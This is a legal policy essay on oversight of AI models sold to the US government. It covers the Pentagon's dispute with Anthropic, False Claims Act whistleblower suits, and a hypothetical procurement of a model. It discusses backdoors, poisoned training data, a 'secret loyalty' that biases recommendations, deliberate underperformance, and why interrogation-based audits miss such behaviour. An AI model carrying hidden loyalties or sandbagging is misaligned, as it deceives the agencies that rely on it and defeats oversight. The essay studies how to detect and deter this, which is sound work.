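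The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade anyone who does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations, under both statutes, on March 3. Anthropic learned of them on March 4, though it states in its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026) that it received the full section 4713 determination on March 19. Also on March 4, the official negotiating with Anthropic emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

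### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude

That official was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He also wrote the four-page memorandum containing the Pentagon's whole rationale. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines, and that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors."

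Anthropic answered that after it hands over a finished model, it has no access to it and can't see the military's prompts, change the model, or shut it down. It said its usage restrictions were only contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. To change Claude's behavior, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no evidence against any of this and stopped pressing the point. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version before delivering it.

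This second argument is much better than the first. A developer that controls training doesn't need access after delivery, because it can build in a trigger beforehand. Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's testing, noting that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw. The government could have cited Lamerton and Roger's experiments, in which questioning a model failed to expose its hidden loyalty.

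But the argument applies equally to every other AI company, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It therefore had to explain why it distrusted Anthropic in particular. It pointed to the company's public statements, the restrictions themselves and two incidents, neither of which involved tampering. In one, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

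### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the statutes have different routes for review. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders before Lin in California, and the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit.

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the designation and both orders, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. The injunction did not affect the section 4713 exclusion (A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). While the appeal was pending, the Pentagon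 reviewed and reaffirmed its decision (MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She read section 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms." Even giving the Pentagon the greatest deference, she found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence, and the letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis, and the government did not defend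 it.

The government can make its best case without alleging sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in the appeal, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty whenever a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The uncertainty he describes is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a supply-chain risk, because the buyer knows in advance about a restriction written into a contract.

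Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges took a view closer to Thayer's. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the section 4713 exclusion. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

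Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. The judges had shown a similar split at oral argument in May, when Rao called the model a "fundamental black box" and Henderson said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

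Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit was holding the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

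### Exclusion without evidence of tampering

The two rulings are compatible because they interpret different statutes. Lin read section 3252 to require some reason to suspect a covert act, but not proof. A credible tip from an engineer or an unexplained change to the training data would probably be enough. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, the Pentagon apparently needs no sign of tampering if it can point to an unpredictable model and a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with operations. CCIA, a trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. The complaint seems fair, though CCIA supported Anthropic in the case.

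The broader reading helps an agency that suspects a backdoor, because backdoors are so hard to prove. But it could also encourage concealment. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it objected to, and the Pentagon excluded it. A developer with the same objections might decide it is safer to accept "any lawful use" and secretly train its model to perform poorly at surveillance. That hidden behavior would be a much worse problem for the military than a restriction written in the contract.

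The government's conduct could also hurt it in a later fraud case. After the designation, the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Michael kept negotiating. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. If the government behaved the same way and then sued a developer over an actual backdoor, the defense would argue that this behavior showed the backdoor was not material.

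### Contracts as a way to govern military AI

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who welcomed GSA's removal of most of its rules on biased models, thinks contracts are a poor way to decide how the military uses AI. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the current approach "regulation by contract." She argues that Congress and the courts should decide questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that officials and companies are settling them in private agreements that bind only the signatories.

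Tillipman's main example is the deal that OpenAI announced with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. The deal allowed any lawful use and referred to existing laws for its limits, which left the Pentagon to interpret them. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman notes that this wording may not cover information about Americans that the system produces incidentally. If the two sides disagree, the company can usually seek a remedy only months or years after the military has done what the company objected to.

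Some of these deals may also lack the usual protections. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction," a flexible arrangement that falls outside the main federal procurement rules. Such a deal has no standard disputes process, and the parties have only the termination rights and remedies they negotiated. The warranties and reporting duties that could cover tampering under an ordinary contract might also be missing. The False Claims Act would still apply to the invoices, because a claim doesn't have to arise under a particular kind of contract.

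Tillipman grants that contracts are flexible. They can also be quicker than legislation, since Congress can take years to pass a law, while a contracting officer can add a term to the next order. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that no legislator does, and Amodei said that Anthropic's proposed limits came from that knowledge. Finally, a contract term can create liability for fraud when a supplier knowingly breaks it and bills anyway, which a general statute about AI might not do.

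Her criticism is strongest where the contract is supposed to restrain the government. The Pentagon can hardly judge its own surveillance neutrally, and a supplier that depends on Pentagon business is in a weak position to object. A contract term against tampering restrains the supplier instead, so the Pentagon has strong reason to enforce it. An honest developer also has little reason to refuse to promise that it has built nothing hidden into its model.

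### Section 1513

In Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to require contractors, through contract terms, to follow it. The framework has to cover insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering with AI systems. That list describes the danger of hidden behaviors much more closely than anything in the White House memoranda or GSA's clause, which mostly address bias and data protection.

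The section imposes its duties on the Pentagon, so it doesn't by itself make a supplier's invoice false. Its requirements bind a supplier only if the procurement regulations or the supplier's contract include them, and the wording will matter a good deal in a fraud case. A duty to run a reasonable program against insider threats would leave the same gap as GSA's "reasonable efforts" rule when one engineer acts alone. If a developer instead had to certify who can change the training data and that it investigates unexplained changes, investigators would have specific statements to check.

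Even a strict security standard would protect less against a chief executive who orders the tampering, because the people who run the insider-threat program usually work for that executive.

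## Schwartz v. TRW and the limits of whistleblower suits

In 1996 the engineer Nira Schwartz sued the defense contractor TRW, alleging that it had misreported how well its missile-defense software could tell warheads from decoys. Her suit ended without a verdict after the government invoked military secrets. An engineer who finds a hidden behavior in an AI model on a classified network could face the same obstacle, along with several that affect all whistleblower suits.

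### The allegations against TRW

The Pentagon was developing an interceptor that would collide with an enemy warhead in space. Rockwell, part of which later became Boeing North American, held one of the contracts and hired TRW to write the software that would pick out the warhead. TRW hired Schwartz in September 1995, and she helped evaluate a planned enhancement to the software. According to *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, she told TRW in February 1996 that the enhancement could not extract the features it needed to identify objects. She demanded that the company inform Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and she sued in April.

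Schwartz later added allegations about the main software and a test flight in June 1997, when a Boeing sensor observed a mock warhead and several decoys. The contractors reported that TRW's software had picked out the mock warhead in an analysis after the flight. In April 1998 they disclosed that this analysis used only about a third of the signals the sensor had collected. Schwartz alleged that they had left out the last seconds of data because the software chose a decoy. TRW denied manipulating the data improperly. GAO saw that a decoy rose in the software's ranking near the end of the data the contractors presented, though the mock warhead stayed on top. GAO could not tell what the missing seconds would have shown.

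Two groups reviewed the software for the government. Nichols Research, a contractor that was helping the Pentagon oversee the project, reported that the software met the requirements in 45 of 48 simulations. But the simulated threats were simple, and Nichols had given the software exact descriptions of the warhead and decoys in advance. It never ran the software on the flight data. The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the Pentagon asked for a second review by five scientists from federally funded research centers. They reported that the software worked, but they relied on signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed. GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. An agency that checks an AI model using only the developer's test records would learn similarly little about tampering.

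The Justice Department declined to join the suit in March 1999, mainly because of these reviews. It also considered a letter from the Army command responsible for the contract, which did not regard the invoices as false claims and noted that a research contract of this type required only "best efforts." Such soft contract language can hurt a whistleblower, and GSA's "reasonable efforts" clause for language models could have a similar effect. A second Army office recommended against joining, citing its conversations with investigators and Schwartz's own wishes. The lead investigator told GAO that his team had not recommended against joining, and Justice Department officials agreed that Schwartz had always wanted their help.

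No court decided whether Schwartz was right. GAO found no fraud and concluded that the contractors had disclosed the test's main results and limitations by April 1998, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who took up the allegations, maintains that his work confirmed them, according to MIT. A later Defense Department investigation cleared two of the scientists who had conducted the second review, MIT News reported.

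### How secrecy ended the suit

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep information out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. In Schwartz's case, the defendants, TRW and Boeing, asked the government for 40 documents, and it withheld 38 as classified. Magistrate Judge Rosalyn Chapman (2002) ruled in *United States ex rel. Schwartz v. TRW, Inc.* that the government had not claimed the privilege properly, because the head of the responsible department must formally claim it after personally considering the matter. She gave the government 60 days to do so.

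The Justice Department then moved to dismiss the whole suit. Representative Howard Berman and Senator Charles Grassley, the main sponsors of the 1986 amendments that strengthened the False Claims Act, objected. Berman argued that a court could hear at least some of the allegations without secret documents because GAO had published an unclassified report on them, according to his office's *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003). His office later wrote that the suit was "stifled" after the Attorney General invoked the privilege. Schwartz also lost a separate whistleblower suit against Raytheon. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that she had not shown how the parties could litigate without sensitive material.

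In principle the privilege only removes evidence and the case continues without it, but a court may dismiss even a strong case if the defendant needs that evidence to defend itself. An American Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a Navy pilot, over Iraq. His family sued Raytheon, alleging that the company knew the Patriot system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Raytheon answered that the Army had known about these limitations and accepted them, but that the company could not prove this without secret documents. Judge Richard Stearns (2008), in *White v. Raytheon Company*, accepted that the family could make a basic case from public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly.

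White's family sued over a death rather than fraud, but an AI supplier could use Raytheon's argument in a fraud case. The supplier's best defense on materiality is that the agency knew about the behavior and kept paying. If the model runs on a classified network, the records of what the agency knew and how it tested the model may be secret, and the supplier could then say it cannot present its defense. Some courts read the secret evidence privately to check whether the defense is valid, but the whistleblower can't help them because she can't see that evidence.

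The government may also lose out because of its own secrecy. In a contract dispute over secret technology, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that if state secrets prevent a court from hearing a contractor's plausible defense, the court may leave both sides where they stood when the suit began (SCOTUSblog's *The Boeing Company v. United States*). If the Pentagon had already paid for a tampered model, the developer might keep the money.

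A whistleblower could avoid some of these problems by suing over unclassified sales. If a developer sold the same tampered model to a civilian agency, the court could probably see the contract and invoices, and an expert could demonstrate the backdoor on an ordinary computer. This would not work if only the classified version had been tampered with.

### Filing a qui tam suit

A relator's case goes through roughly these steps:

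1. The relator hires a lawyer. Courts generally do not let relators represent themselves, because the claim belongs to the government. Judge Richard Paez (2000), in *U.S. ex rel. Schwartz v. TRW Inc*, disqualified Schwartz as relator and refused to reconsider appointing a lawyer for her. By 2002 she had a lawyer and was pursuing the fraud claims again.
2. The relator files the complaint under seal and gives the Justice Department a written account of substantially all the important evidence. The seal nominally lasts 60 days, but the department took almost three years to decide on Schwartz's case.
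3. The department joins or declines. Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of suits succeed without it.
4. If the department declines, the relator can continue alone. The defendant will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case before it has to hand over any documents.
5. If the suit succeeds, the relator gets a share of the recovery. A court can reduce it for someone who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for taking part gets nothing.

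The last rule matters for an engineer who trained a secret loyalty into a model on the chief executive's orders. She took part in the fraud but arguably did not plan or initiate it, so she might keep a full share if prosecutors do not charge her. An engineer who thought of the backdoor himself has much less reason to come forward.

Under the first-to-file bar, nobody except the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts while an earlier one is pending. If two engineers on the same team both know about a backdoor, each has a reason to file quickly, because the second to file may get nothing, even with better evidence.

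But a relator who hurries may fail to plead enough detail. Federal court rules require a plaintiff to state the circumstances of fraud "with particularity," which roughly means who did what, when, where and how. An engineer may know how a colleague poisoned a model's training data without having seen an invoice. Some appeals courts require details of an actual bill, at least in most cases. Others accept a detailed account of the scheme with good reasons to infer that the company billed the government for the model. Public records of federal contracts would help the engineer support that inference, unless the contract was secret.

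Under the public-disclosure bar, a judge must normally dismiss a relator's suit if news reports, federal reports or certain federal hearings have already revealed substantially the same allegations, unless the government objects. The suit can also continue if the relator is an "original source," for example because she gave the government independent information that materially adds to the public account. Suppose a newspaper reports that an agency's coding assistant contains a backdoor. An engineer who can prove that the chief executive ordered it would have a good claim to be an original source, but an outside researcher who only confirmed the newspaper's story would not.

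### The evidence an engineer can bring

Insiders are so important for uncovering hidden behaviors because they can tell investigators where to look. An engineer who saw a colleague write poisoned training examples may be able to name the backdoor's trigger, and an investigator could then reproduce the behavior in minutes. If a model has a secret loyalty, an insider can point to the training examples that created it and to messages explaining why someone wrote them.

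The most useful evidence would connect the tampering to the sale. A court would want to know who changed the model and when, which version the agency received, and whether anyone who knew about the change also knew about the contract. File names, dates and internal messages could establish these facts without a copy of the model.

Courts have often tolerated whistleblowers who kept documents reasonably related to their claims, despite confidentiality agreements, but they are less tolerant of wholesale copying. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against a whistleblower who had taken about 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. Copying a model's weights would be even harder to justify, since they may be a company's most valuable secret and the Justice Department can demand them once it knows what to ask for. Federal trade secrets law protects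 someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the secret.

Classified evidence is even more dangerous, because the engineer can give it only to people with the right clearance, through approved channels. Even documents from officials may not be safe to pass on. Pentagon investigators gave Schwartz redacted documents from the TRW inquiry, and she gave copies to Postol. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) found that the Pentagon's missile-defense agency should have reviewed the redacted versions first, but nobody had sent them there. An engineer with classified evidence should talk to a lawyer with a clearance before copying anything.

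### Protection from retaliation

The False Claims Act forbids employers to punish employees, contractors or agents for taking lawful steps to support a fraud suit or stop a violation. Someone who wins a retaliation claim can get her job back, double back pay and compensation for other losses. She has to show that she did something the Act protects, and that her employer knew about it and punished her because of it.

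People who complain about safety without mentioning fraud may fail to meet the second requirement. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran clinical trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She repeatedly told her supervisors about departures from the trial's rules and then contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day. The trial judge dismissed her retaliation claim, ruling that she had not adequately alleged either that the Act protected her complaints or that Ventavia knew of any protected activity. The Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in November 2026, in an opinion by Judge Willett. An AI engineer who tells her manager only that a dataset "looks unsafe" could have the same problem. She would be better protected if she wrote that the company was billing an agency for a model that didn't meet the terms of its contract.

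Two other statutes, 41 U.S.C. 4712 for civilian contracts and 10 U.S.C. 4701 for defense contracts, protect employees of contractors and subcontractors who report gross mismanagement, violations of law related to a contract, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Employees can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, GAO or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. These statutes suit an engineer who has found a backdoor but doesn't know whether any invoice was false. But a developer that sells only through a reseller may argue that it isn't a subcontractor, and neither statute applies to intelligence agencies, which have separate rules.

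Grassley, who had objected to the dismissal of Schwartz's suit, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and two representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill went to the labor committee. As introduced, it would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, certain security lapses, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It does not require a government contract, so it could cover an engineer at a developer that sells only through resellers or gives its model away. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill offers whistleblowers no share of any recovery, so an engineer who expects to lose her career in the industry would still have more reason to file a qui tam suit if she could.

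### When the government dismisses the suit

The Justice Department can seek to have a relator's suit dismissed even if the suit meets every other requirement. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a former consultant alleged that a company had helped hospitals overbill Medicare. The department declined to join the suit, but after years of litigation it asked a judge to dismiss it over the relator's objection. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the department. It held that the government can join late if it shows good cause and then seek dismissal, which judges should grant in all but the most exceptional cases. The government usually needs only a reasonable argument that the suit's burdens outweigh its benefits.

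The Fifth Circuit applied this rule to Jackson, who had alleged that Pfizer's vaccine data were unreliable. The government told the court that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. The judges let the government end the case. The dismissal bars Jackson, but not the government, from bringing the claims again.

There are good reasons for the government to have this power. The relator is suing over the government's money, and government employees have to find the documents and testify. The government can also use dismissal to protect secrets. In another case, it obtained dismissal partly to avoid disclosing classified information, and the judge relied on a classified submission (Midpage's *USA ex rel. Steven Mateski*). A suit over a backdoor could pose a similar danger, because anyone could use the trigger if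 a court published it before the agency replaced the model. Keeping the trigger under seal might be enough to prevent this, though, and a judge could ask the government why a seal wouldn't work.

The power is more worrying when officials want to end a suit for reasons of their own. An agency that depends heavily on one developer's model might not want a trial to show that its staff ignored warnings. The relator is entitled to a hearing, but she will probably lose if the department offers a plausible argument about cost.

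### The constitutional challenge

A few judges think relators should not be able to sue for the government at all. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, filed in 2019, a whistleblower accused her employer and related companies of Medicare fraud. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle became the first judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional under the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers get their posts.

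On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit reversed her, holding that relators are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that a relator's role ends with the case, nobody else can take it over, and the only pay is a share of any recovery. At least four other federal appeals courts had already rejected constitutional challenges, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

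The hardest question is whether the executive branch keeps enough control over relators, and Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* notes that the judges did not decide it. Mizelle still has to consider the Constitution's Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and its Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

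Opponents of qui tam suits argue that suing on the government's behalf is an executive power, yet a relator chooses whom to accuse and which legal theory to use even though no president appointed her or can fire her. Defenders answer that Congress has passed such laws since the founding period, and that relators pursue a private interest in their share of the money. They can also cite *Polansky* to argue that the president has a good deal of control over these suits, because the Justice Department can join or dismiss almost any of them. The power to dismiss makes whistleblower suits fragile, but it may also help them survive constitutional review.

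The Supreme Court has not decided whether the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are constitutional, but three justices have shown interest in the question. In *Polansky*, Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, and Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wanted the Court to consider the issue in an appropriate case. ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov, Holding That FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Are Constitutional* notes that it takes four justices to accept an appeal.

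Other courts may rule first on whether qui tam suits are constitutional. The Third Circuit heard arguments in March 2026 about the award against the drug company Janssen, but that case has since gone to mediation and may settle before the judges rule. Two Fifth Circuit judges called in 2025 for the issue to be reconsidered, while the Sixth Circuit declined in January 2026 to revisit it. The Justice Department has joined one pending case to defend qui tam suits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

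If the challengers win, the government could still bring fraud cases itself, and an engineer could still send it a tip. But she would lose her right to a share of any recovery and her power to pursue the case if officials showed no interest. Losing that power would matter most when officials had reason not to investigate a hidden behavior.

### Loyalties that favor the executive branch

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worry about such a case. They argue that executive agencies have every reason to look for a model's loyalty to its developer or to a foreign government, but no reason to look for loyalty to executive officials themselves. Those officials also have a lot of influence over developers through contracts, export licenses for chips and antitrust enforcement. A company might build a biased model to win favor without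 any official asking for one.

The False Claims Act has the same weakness. The Justice Department decides whether to join a whistleblower's suit and can usually get it dismissed, and a department head can claim that the evidence is secret. If a model secretly favored a powerful official, that official or his allies might influence all three decisions.

The executive branch still has some incentive to look. It includes people with different interests, such as inspectors general and career investigators. One of those investigators pressed for a second review of TRW's software because he distrusted the first. Administrations also change, and the deadline for suing is long enough that officials who take office after an election could investigate a model that had favored their predecessors. That process would be slow, and the model could do a lot of damage in the meantime, but the possibility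 gives a developer some reason to refuse.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch with legal authority to test the models the government uses. They suggest giving this role to an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of their argument, names GAO as a possible choice.

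In reviewing Schwartz's allegations, GAO found things that the Justice Department had missed or ignored, such as the thin basis for the Army's advice. But GAO depended on the Pentagon for evidence, and the missile-defense office took about four months to release key documents. When MIT tried to investigate its own scientists' part in the affair, it could not get the classified information it needed, and the Defense Department ended up running the inquiry.

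GAO's independence in that case is also open to some doubt. Subrata Ghoshroy (2005), the lead technical analyst on the review, wrote to Berman that GAO's lawyers had steered it to protect the contractors. Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone else had falsified or covered up data. GAO instead answered whether the contractors had disclosed the test's key results and limitations. Part of its answer relied on spoken disclosures that nobody could document, from an August 1997 meeting that Ghoshroy believed had probably never happened. By his account, GAO's inspector general found only minor problems, chiefly a failure to tell Berman formally about the changed question. Ghoshroy was a party to the dispute, and his letter does not prove that GAO acted in bad faith. Still, an evaluator that answers to Congress can depend on the agency it is investigating for both documents and expertise.

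An evaluator for AI would therefore need a legal right to inspect models' weights and training data, including those on classified networks, and Congress should specify the question the evaluator must answer. The researchers suggest that independent groups start by auditing commercial models, since many officials use the same ones. That could catch some obvious biases. But most outside groups can only question a model, so they would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty, and they wouldn't see a version altered only for the government. The researchers hope that a company under pressure from an official could reply that auditors would detect any hidden loyalty, but with current methods the official would have little reason to believe that.

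A congressional evaluator could report its findings, but it probably could not sue. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove, in that case the head of GAO. Enforcement would still depend on the Justice Department or a whistleblower. The evaluator could also hinder a whistleblower's suit, because a GAO report counts as a public disclosure. If GAO reported a secret loyalty before an engineer filed suit, she would have to show that she was an original source. Congress could avoid this by exempting the evaluator's reports from the public disclosure bar.

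## One tampered model under four sets of facts

As of December 2026, no publicly known False Claims Act case concerned a behavior deliberately hidden in an AI model. The existing cases involve AI in other ways and leave most questions about tampering open. Suppose an agency pays $60 million for a model with a secret loyalty. The legal outcome depends heavily on who knew about the loyalty, and a large developer might lose no more than a day's revenue.

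### Existing cases about AI

The closest ruling concerns eviCore, a company that decides for health insurers whether a treatment is medically necessary. Two former employees and another relator alleged that eviCore told reviewers to approve whole categories of requests automatically, and that it used AI to approve others based on flawed criteria. They called this a "worthless" service that caused insurers to bill Medicare and Medicaid for unnecessary care. Judge Marrero dismissed the suit in his *Decision and Order* (2021). Sidley's *Second Circuit Leaves Open Novel Legal Theory* (2023) explains that he did not consider the service worthless, since the automatic approvals had limits, with some covering only the first three requests in a course of treatment.

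In *Doe v. EviCore Healthcare MSI, LLC* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed on the narrower ground that the relators had not identified one unnecessary procedure that eviCore had approved. The judges added that automation does not necessarily suggest fraud, since Medicare's own manual encourages contractors to automate medical reviews. They did not decide whether flawed AI can count as a worthless service.

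In another case, the wound-care company Vohra and its owner agreed in November 2025 to pay $45 million. The government alleged that Vohra had deliberately programmed its records software to bill Medicare for a surgical procedure even when the doctor had done something simpler and cheaper, according to *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida). The settlement did not establish liability. The government did not describe the software as AI, and Vohra had built it for its own billing, not to sell to an agency.

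In three other cases, AI was a tool that somebody used, not a product sold to an agency:

- Troy Health, an insurer, admitted enrolling people in its Medicare plans without their consent. It had also offered pharmacies kickbacks for referrals sent through its AI platform. It paid a criminal penalty of $1,430,008, according to the Justice Department's *Troy Health, Inc. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement*.
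- An appeals board found in August 2026 that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute, as reported by Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*.
- A whistleblower's suit against Mountain West Anesthesia ended after the whistleblower's own expert submitted a report with citations and testimony that an AI had made up, according to ArentFox Schiff's *$37 Million FCA Settlement*.

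Exaggerated claims about AI have drawn more attention than sabotage. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (2026) reports that Rhombus Power, which said its software had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, often failed to deliver what it advertised to the military. A former vice president sued the company in the summer of 2026 over products it sold abroad. Rhombus says an outside law firm found nothing to corroborate the allegations. The government has often used laws other than the False Claims Act to act against companies for overstating what their AI could do. O’Melveny cites actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission.

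A case about a tampered model could exist without the public knowing, because new whistleblower suits begin under seal. Whistleblowers had filed more than 780 suits in fiscal year 2026 by April, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) calls False Claims Act enforcement involving AI "active and expanding" but doesn't name a case.

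### The hypothetical purchase

Suppose an agency buys a language model that helps its staff compare suppliers and draft policy. The agency pays 24 monthly invoices of $2.5 million each, for a total of $60 million. The price is realistic. Ask Sage, which gives the Army and other military customers access to AI models, had two contracts worth about $60 million over five years, according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*.

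Somebody trained the model to favor one cloud-computing company. The model recommends that company slightly too often and leaves some of the company's failures out of summaries. The contract includes GSA's clause on language models, which requires the supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Before the award, the agency asked in writing whether anyone had trained the model to favor a commercial, political or personal interest, and said the answer would affect its decision. The supplier signed a statement that nobody had. Most agencies probably don't ask this question, and without the supplier's answer the government's case would be weaker in every version below.

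Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect contractors to argue that human judgment caused any damage. The supplier here might say that officials were free to ignore the model's advice. That argument might matter if the agency sued over a bad cloud contract, but it matters much less under the False Claims Act, because the agency's loss is the money it paid for the model.

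### The company's leaders knew

Suppose the developer's chief executive ordered the tampering and then signed the statement. This is the easiest version for the government:

- **Claim:** Each of the 24 invoices asks an agency for money.
- **Falsity:** The developer won the contract with a lie, which taints every invoice. It also broke its promise to make reasonable efforts at objectivity.
- **Knowledge:** The chief executive knew about both the tampering and the sale, and a court would attribute that knowledge to the company.
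- **Materiality:** The agency asked about this exact problem before buying and paid without knowing the truth.
- **Causation:** The developer sent the invoices itself, and the chief executive's lie led the agency to accept the contract.

The likely defendants are the company and the chief executive. The government could demand the full amount from either, as it could from eClinicalWorks and its founders.

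The damages could be considerably lower if the chief executive ordered the tampering just after the 12th invoice. The original statement would then have been true and the first $30 million honestly earned. The government would have to base its case on the later invoices and on the developer's failure to give notice of the change within seven days.

### One engineer acted alone

Now suppose an engineer who owns shares in the cloud company poisoned the training data without telling anybody. The invoices are still claims, and the signed statement is still false, although the person who signed it believed it. If the developer had sensible security, it may have kept its promise to make reasonable efforts. The falsehood is as material as before because of the agency's question, so the company's liability depends mainly on whether it knew.

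Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn while doing their jobs, but they disagree about employees who act for themselves. In *United States v. Ridglea State Bank* (1966), the Fifth Circuit declined to attribute an employee's knowledge to a bank when the employee was not trying to benefit it. In *United States v. O'Connell* (1989), the First Circuit held that a company can be liable under the False Claims Act for an employee who acts with apparent authority, even if the company gains nothing. An employee has apparent authority when the company's conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that the employee is acting for it.

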